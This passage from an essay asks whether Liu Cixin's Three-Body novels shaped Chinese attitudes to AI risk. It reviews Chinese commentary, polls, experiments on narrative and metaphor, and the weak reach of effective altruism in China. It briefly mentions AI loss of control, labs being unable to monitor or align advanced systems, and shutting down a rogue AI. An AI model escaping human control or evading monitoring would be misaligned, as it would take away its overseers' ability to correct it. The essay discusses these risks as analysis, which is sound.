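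AI engineers have other fiction to draw on. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu thinks society may end up with either communism or the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a Polish video game set in a city ruled by corporations. He expects AI to match him soon at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes models run fast. After that, he may have to direct AI agents instead, as a "mecha pilot", a term for the people who steer giant robots in Japanese cartoons.

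He keeps working because other companies would build the same models even if he slowed down or sabotaged his own company's training runs. This resembles dark forest reasoning, in which each side acts on what it expects of the others, but he bases it on what he sees in his industry. He mainly fears that a few companies, above all Anthropic, will control the best AI. That fear could crowd out concern about alignment even without Liu's imagery.

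Even the comparison with alien minds can reach Chinese readers from an American company. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) presented it under the title 异类心智, or "alien minds". The phrase suggests a mind of a different kind more than a visitor from space. The article compares engineers to gardeners who grow a model in a greenhouse and feed it human writing, but cannot explain line by line how it works. It also reports Pachocki's admission that no lab has solved how to monitor and align such systems. So a writer can call AI alien and still make clear that people produced it.

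Science fiction can also give people a reason to dismiss the subject. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How dangerous will AI really be?"), the popular science writer Fang Shimin (2026) says that anyone who expects a superintelligence to wipe out humanity has read or watched too much science fiction. He still takes loss of control seriously, because AI that can improve its own code might one day evolve without human intervention. He distrusts pictures of extinction partly because they are vivid, so a more vivid one would be unlikely to persuade him.

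Chinese writers on AI who draw on fiction don't necessarily draw on Liu's. In *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, the management scholar Sherman Xie (2025) lists eight books and twelve films and television series about threatening AI, and all twenty are Western. Two of the books are nonfiction. He was writing in English for a Lithuanian journal, which may have influenced the list, and Liu's trilogy is not about AI.

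The novelist Chen Qiufan mentions the trilogy in *人工智能时代的科幻创作* ("Writing science fiction in the age of AI", 2025). He treats its Hugo Award as a sign that non-Western visions of technology have entered the mainstream, after a long period in which Western writers supplied the concepts. He is interested in who gets to tell stories about technology. People's Daily introduced its October interview with Liu by calling the novel a lens on real-world developments, naming AI first and spaceflight second. Neither text uses the plot to explain a risk from AI.

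But some writers' arguments depend on the novels. Zhang Xiaoyu's civilization contract relies on their idea of a technological explosion. The contract doesn't fit neatly under either of the other hypotheses, because Zhang takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but looks for safety in the AI's fear of its successors, a fear people would not have to design. Liu himself shows that a person can imagine in detail how humans lose control and still welcome what follows.

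AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays on AI risk. *Superintelligence Strategy*, with its threats of sabotage, attracted only six articles, while "AI 2027", a scenario of a race to superintelligence, and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attracted more than twenty each. *Superintelligence Strategy* should have attracted more if the dark forest had made Chinese readers especially receptive to arguments about preemption. It probably did poorly because deterrence between China and the United States is a sensitive subject and because readers of technology news are more interested in what AI can do. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the two countries, although it is central to all four essays.

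### Surveys of how worried people are

Chinese readers had known the trilogy for years by 2019, when the World Risk Poll included questions about AI. The poll, funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, surveyed about 150,000 people in 142 countries. Lisa-Maria Neudert and colleagues at Oxford reported that 9 per cent of respondents in China expected AI to do mostly harm over the next twenty years, compared with 47 per cent in North America. If the novels strongly encouraged fear of AI, the figure would probably be higher in China, where they were most popular.

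However, the comparison is little evidence for or against a small effect. China and North America differ in economic growth, news coverage and trust in government, any of which could matter more than a novel. Most people in China have not read the trilogy, and the poll question was about harm in general. The poll also predates ChatGPT by three years.

People can support safety rules for AI without supporting a slowdown. In April 2023, Zeng Yi's group polled 566 people in China online about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. About 27 per cent supported such a pause, while more than 90 per cent wanted ethics, safety and governance rules for large models. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent the wider public, let alone Chinese AI researchers.

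There is even less evidence about the companies. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI firms take human-level AI seriously but are less convinced about superintelligence, even though some of their leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Engineers who know the novels' term "technological explosion" should find a sudden leap to superintelligence easier to imagine than most people do. So if jacquesthibs is right, the novels have had limited influence where it would matter most.

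### Experiments with stories and metaphors

Stories can change what people believe, but usually not by much. In 2016 the communication researchers Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined 37 tests of whether stories move beliefs towards the views they express, with 7,376 participants in all. The average correlation was 0.17, roughly what one would see if 58 per cent of people who read a story shared its view, compared with 42 per cent of those who didn't read it. The effect on attitudes was similar, at 0.19. Liu's novels would probably have a smaller effect on views of AI, since readers would first have to connect his aliens with machines.

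An experiment on crime comes closer to showing how imagery could crowd out concern about alignment. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about rising crime in a city and asked what should be done. About three quarters proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police or prisons, when the report called crime a beast, compared with 56 per cent when it called crime a virus. Those who read the virus version were more likely to suggest social reform. Similarly, people might propose defences against an AI described as an alien, but better teaching for one described as a badly taught student.

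Gerard Steen and colleagues then ran four follow-up experiments, which included a version of the report with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they got. Similarly, any alarming text about AI could raise concern, and the choice of image could matter very little.

Concern about one danger doesn't necessarily reduce concern about another. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. The experiments didn't test the kind of crowding out at issue here, where people remain worried but choose the wrong remedy.

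None of these experiments used Liu's novels. Studies of Chinese science fiction often rely on close reading instead. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, for example, Nummi (2022) closely reads two stories about AI and argues that such visions influence policy and business. Close reading can identify the ideas in a story, but showing whether readers adopted them requires research on readers. Nummi also describes a more obvious candidate for influence than the trilogy, Han Song's *Red Star Over America* (2000), in which an AI called Amando decides the course of everyone's life in China.

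A direct test would randomly assign Chinese adults who had not read the trilogy to read one of three texts: Luo Ji's argument applied to AI, an explanation of how training gives an AI its aims, or something unrelated to AI. Participants would then say how worried they were and divide a budget between faster development, defence and alignment. If the dark forest text raised worry but reduced spending on alignment, compared with the unrelated text, that would be evidence of crowding out. With about 1,500 people in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 45 per cent in the share who were worried. However, reading a short extract could not reproduce the effect of knowing the novels for years.

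### Did the novels leave less for effective altruism to add?

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them give great weight to people who will live in the distant future. The rationalist community, which formed around websites such as LessWrong, wants to reason more clearly. Both movements did much to make AI safety a cause in the West, but neither has many followers in China. One possible explanation is that the trilogy, which follows humanity to the end of the universe, had already given Chinese readers a long-term view.

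In Chen's report for Global Times, Liu says the biggest reason for the trilogy's success was China's rapid economic rise, which led readers to look beyond their immediate concerns. If so, readers already had this interest before the novels, though the novels may also have strengthened it.

These movements also offer much more than a long view. Effective altruists argue that future people matter morally, compare ways of helping them and sometimes change careers as a result. Someone can enjoy a story that spans millions of years without doing any of this. Western readers don't seem to treat the novels as a substitute for these movements, since LessWrong users have discussed them at length and still work on AI safety.

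The novels might instead make altruism look naive. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) lists several cultural obstacles to spreading rationalist ideas and AI safety there, including a "Dark World" outlook in which other people are out to get you and strength counts for more than kindness. That sounds much like the dark forest, but alkjash, who left China at the age of four, presents the list as intuition and anecdote, drawn largely from an older generation of emigrants and from Chinese popular media. Some readers may also have liked the novels because they already held this outlook, rather than getting it from the novels.

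Language, institutions and politics explain the movements' weak reach in China more simply. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older forum post, says the Chinese forums for these ideas are made up mostly of expatriates or people living abroad, who write in English and repeat Western concepts. Effective altruists were also cautious about expanding. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, advised against rushing to translate their ideas into other languages. Since 2017 foreign non-profit organisations have had to register with the police and find an official sponsor to operate in mainland China. The message is also politically harder to accept from American companies that want to keep advanced chips out of China. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority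 rather than a foreign demand, as they came to see climate change. Some of them may also feel less need for the message because they trust the state to stop a rogue AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing simply shutting the AI down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible.

AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese coverage of "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay probably reached more than a million readers in total. About 85 per cent of the 61 sources reported the Western arguments without taking sides. Many Chinese readers are therefore willing to read about AI risk in their own language, whether or not they would join the movements that developed the arguments. Their interest suggests that the novels have not met the demand for ideas about AI risk.
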